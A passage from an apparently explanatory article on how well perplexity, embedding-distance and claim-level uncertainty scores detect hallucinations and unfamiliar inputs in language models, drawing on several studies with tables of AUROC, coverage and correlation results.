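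Smirnov mostly tested another kind of tool, classifiers trained on examples of human and AI text. One of them gave the median formal essay by a native English speaker a 99.5% chance of being AI-written, but gave AI text generated with high randomness only 10.5%. Correcting the grammar of essays by non-native speakers raised the essays' AI scores by 0.15 to 0.21.

Unfamiliarity does not explain these false alarms. The classifier flagged about 5% of ordinary human answers, whether or not they were in its training data. It flagged 72% of scripted dialogue, which was not in the data but is highly predictable. Smirnov writes that the classifier's main direction "reads predictability, not familiarity". That predictability is internal to the classifier and only weakly linked to an outside model's perplexity, so the scores in the table are more direct evidence about likelihood.

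A perplexity threshold would therefore be a poor way to flag domains with little training data. A small country's statute could easily pass because it is written in standard legal English, while a post about a famous football club could fail because it uses slang.

### Distance from the training data

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, replaced likelihood with distance. They studied models that turn one text into another, such as summarisers and translators, and their method has four steps:

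1. Average the model's last-layer hidden states over the tokens of the input, and separately over the tokens of the output. This gives an input embedding and an output embedding.
2. Fit a multidimensional bell curve to the embeddings of the training inputs, and another to those of the training outputs, which people wrote.
3. Fit background curves to general web text, using the web texts themselves for inputs and the model's own responses to them for outputs.
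4. For each new text, compute

relative distance = Mahalanobis distance from the training curve − Mahalanobis distance from the background curve

A positive value suggests that the text is unfamiliar. For a Gaussian distribution, the Mahalanobis distance equals −2 times the log density, plus a constant. The relative distance is therefore another likelihood ratio, computed on embeddings instead of words.

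The summariser in the test was PEGASUS, fine-tuned on BBC news articles. The table gives the AUROC for telling other sources from the BBC.

| Source | Perplexity of the summary | Relative distance of the article | Relative distance of the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail | 0.424 | 0.828 | 0.958 |
| 38 news publications | 0.665 | 0.930 | 0.962 |
| Reddit stories | 0.909 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
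| Forum discussions | 0.800 | 0.997 | 0.993 |
| Chat dialogues | 0.851 | 0.999 | 0.998 |

On CNN and Daily Mail articles, perplexity did worse than guessing, because the summaries tended to have lower perplexity than those of BBC articles. Some of these summaries had nothing to do with the article. The model gave the summary "All images are copyrighted" both for a story about a man who fled from the police into a creek and for one about a skull-shaped crisp. A stock sentence like this is probably easy to predict. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that very frequent generated strings were often wrong.

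Subtracting the background distance helped most for inputs, where it raised the AUROC on CNN and Daily Mail from 0.651 to 0.828. For summaries, ordinary Mahalanobis distance already reached an AUROC of 0.944.

The translator was trained on WMT15, a collection of English-French sentence pairs. Relative distance on the English inputs detected medical texts with an AUROC of 0.84, and the Koran and software texts with 0.96. Perplexity scored 0.36 on medical texts, 0.66 on the Koran and 0.34 on software texts. No method detected legal texts, for which the best AUROC was 0.511. The legal texts shared much of their vocabulary with the training data. Of the distinct words in the legal sample, 48.8% also occurred in a sample of the training data, compared with 45.4% for held-out WMT15 sentences.

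The legal texts were also among the model's best translations, so an error filter did little harm by letting them through. Passing them would be a bigger problem for a detector meant to flag subjects with little training data, because a statute can use ordinary words to state rules that hardly any other document describes.

### Combining perplexity with distance

A system that rejects every unfamiliar text would also withhold good summaries and translations. Ren and colleagues therefore tested how well their scores predict quality. Crowd workers rated 400 summaries, 100 from each of four sources, on a scale from 1 to 5. The table gives Kendall's rank correlation between each score and the ratings, with signs set so that a higher correlation is better. A correlation of 0.3 means that, ignoring ties, the score and the ratings put 65% of pairs in the same order.

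| Score | BBC only | All four sources |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 |
| Relative distance of the summary | 0.053 | 0.385 |
| Sum of the two percentile ranks | 0.250 | 0.415 |

Perplexity is useful among BBC articles, where distance is almost unrelated to quality. On chat dialogues, perplexity's correlation with quality fell to 0.068. Adding the perplexity and distance ranks worked nearly as well as perplexity alone on BBC articles, and better than either score alone on the mixture. Raising the abstention rate under the combined score excluded Reddit stories and dialogues first and BBC articles last.

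For translation, the combination raised the correlation with an automatic measure of quality from 0.286 to 0.361 over all sources. Within single sources, it often raised the correlation only a little or lowered it, as with the Koran (from 0.222 to 0.161) and software texts (from 0.225 to 0.154). The distance seems mainly to separate sources that the model translates well from those it translates badly, rather than good translations from bad ones within a source. For summaries, the combination also raised the correlation within CNN and Daily Mail, from 0.186 to 0.350, but this result is based on only 100 ratings.

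All these results measure distance from the data for a particular task. CNN articles were unfamiliar compared with the BBC articles used for fine-tuning, regardless of what was in the summariser's pretraining data, and the translator had no broad pretraining on the web. The detector flagged Reddit text almost perfectly, even though Reddit is a very large source of web text. A high score from the same system would not distinguish a Reddit post from a story from a tiny language community.

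### Confident errors after post-training

In the ten-token example, the model gave the false name a low probability. Post-training, which turns a pretrained base model into an assistant, can remove that warning. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five base models with their post-trained versions on 22,267 questions from PopQA and TriviaQA. It defines confidence as 1 divided by perplexity and counts an error as confident if that score is at least 0.95, or a perplexity of about 1.05 or less.

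The number of confident errors rose by a factor of 10 to 35. The next table shows the coverage and selective risk, calculated from the counts, for a system with a threshold of 0.95.

| Model | Coverage, base → post-trained | Selective risk, base → post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 11% → 25% | 4% → 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 9% → 31% | 3% → 26% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6% → 25% | 3% → 11% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 8% → 24% | 3% → 11% |
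| Qwen3-14B | 13% → 39% | 4% → 23% |

Raising the threshold helps only a little. Withholding the least confident fifth of these answers raised accuracy from 75% to 78% for the post-trained Mistral-7B and from 74% to 79% for Qwen3-8B.

The paper's tables are inconsistent on several of these counts, and even on whether post-training raised or lowered accuracy. Two separate sets of counts show at least a tenfold rise in confident errors, so the increase is much more certain than the exact figures.

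Part of the rise comes from the chat format, but three post-trained models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as their base versions when both got the same plain prompt. Huang and colleagues also followed one Llama model through its stages of training. Its confident errors rose from 63 in the base model to 258 after it learned from example answers, 621 after training on preferences between answers, and 852 after reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards.

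A Mistral model seemed to break the pattern, as its confident errors fell from 186 to 13 after training on example answers. It had started to reply in full sentences, and the less predictable function words lowered its average confidence. With a threshold of 0.80, it made slightly more confident errors than the base model. Averaging can therefore make a model look more cautious than it is, just as it can hide a false name in a fluent sentence.

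Confident errors were most common for fairly obscure subjects, with between 10 and 10,000 Wikipedia page views a month. The post-trained Mistral-7B made confident errors on 9% of PopQA questions, which include many obscure subjects, and on 5% of TriviaQA questions. It got more PopQA questions wrong, and its wrong answers there were also more likely to be confident (15%, against 11% on TriviaQA). A flag for sparse domains would work only if wrong answers in those domains were less likely to be confident.

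Mistral-7B also ranked the correct answers to obscure questions lower. When it made a confident error, the first token of the correct answer had a median rank of 6 among the model's options on TriviaQA and 42 on PopQA, so checking the second-ranked token on PopQA would rarely recover the answer.

Sampling more answers didn't help much. At moderate randomness, 68% of Mistral's confident errors persisted, and the correct answer appeared in only 7% of the new samples. The AUROC of semantic entropy for telling right answers from wrong ones dropped from 0.78 in base models to 0.51 in post-trained ones. Probes on the hidden states did better, separating confident right answers from confident wrong ones in versions of Mistral-7B with an AUROC of about 0.77 to 0.81 from the middle layers onwards.

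Huang and colleagues propose a change to preference training that limits how far the training can push two answers apart. The change cut confident errors by 35% after eight passes over the training data, but by only 2% after one pass. They tested only open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters giving short answers, so the size of the effect may differ in leading models.

### Checking the question, the answer or each claim

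A single score for a long answer doesn't show which details are wrong. *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) divides 157 biographies written by ChatGPT into 18,785 short units, such as a date or a place, and labels 15% of them false. One sentence, for example, gives the right date of birth but the wrong town. The paper then tests whether token probabilities from 17 other models can find the false units.

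With Llama-3-8B, likelihood had an AUROC of 0.57. At its best threshold it caught 74% of the false units, but only 18% of the units it flagged were false, barely more than the 15% that random flagging would give. The best method, Focus, had an AUROC of 0.78. It caught 66% of the false units, and 38% of the units it flagged were false. Focus scores only keywords, adjusts their probabilities for how rare the words are in a million web documents, and carries uncertainty forward from earlier words to later ones that depend on them.

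Carrying uncertainty forward helps because false details tend to come late in a sentence. In the first six words of a sentence, 9% were false, compared with 36% of the last six, yet the models' confidence rose as the sentence went on. Once a model has invented a football club, for example, the club's invented country may be easy to predict. But Focus also often flags correct names, since any specific name is harder to predict than the words around it.

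The three levels of checking therefore catch different failures:

| Check on | Can catch | Often misses |
|---|---|---|
| The question | text unlike the reference set, before the model writes anything | errors on familiar-looking questions, and sparse subjects described in common words |
| The whole answer | stock replies, and guesses that change between samples | one false detail among many true ones, and errors that repeat |
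| Each claim | a doubtful name, date or place in an otherwise sound text | false details that the model rates as nearly certain |

Ren and colleagues found that distance worked better on inputs for translation and on outputs for summaries. They suggest that this is because a bad summary, such as one that repeats itself, looks very different from a human one. A wrong date of birth would barely move the embedding of a whole biography, so distance is unlikely to catch the error on either inputs or outputs.

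A developer can run all three checks, but each one adds false alarms, just as each separate domain threshold adds a chance of failure. In *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025) treat the detection of wrong answers as a multiple-testing problem and adapt statistical methods for running several tests at once.

Some errors will pass all three checks. Suppose a user asks in ordinary English when the minor Maltese bishop was ordained, and a post-trained model gives the same wrong year every time, with a probability of 0.97. The checks miss the error because the question looks normal, the answer is fluent and consistent, and the year has a high probability. A probe might still catch it. Otherwise the system has to compare the claim with an outside source, which may be hard to find for a subject that little has been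 written about.
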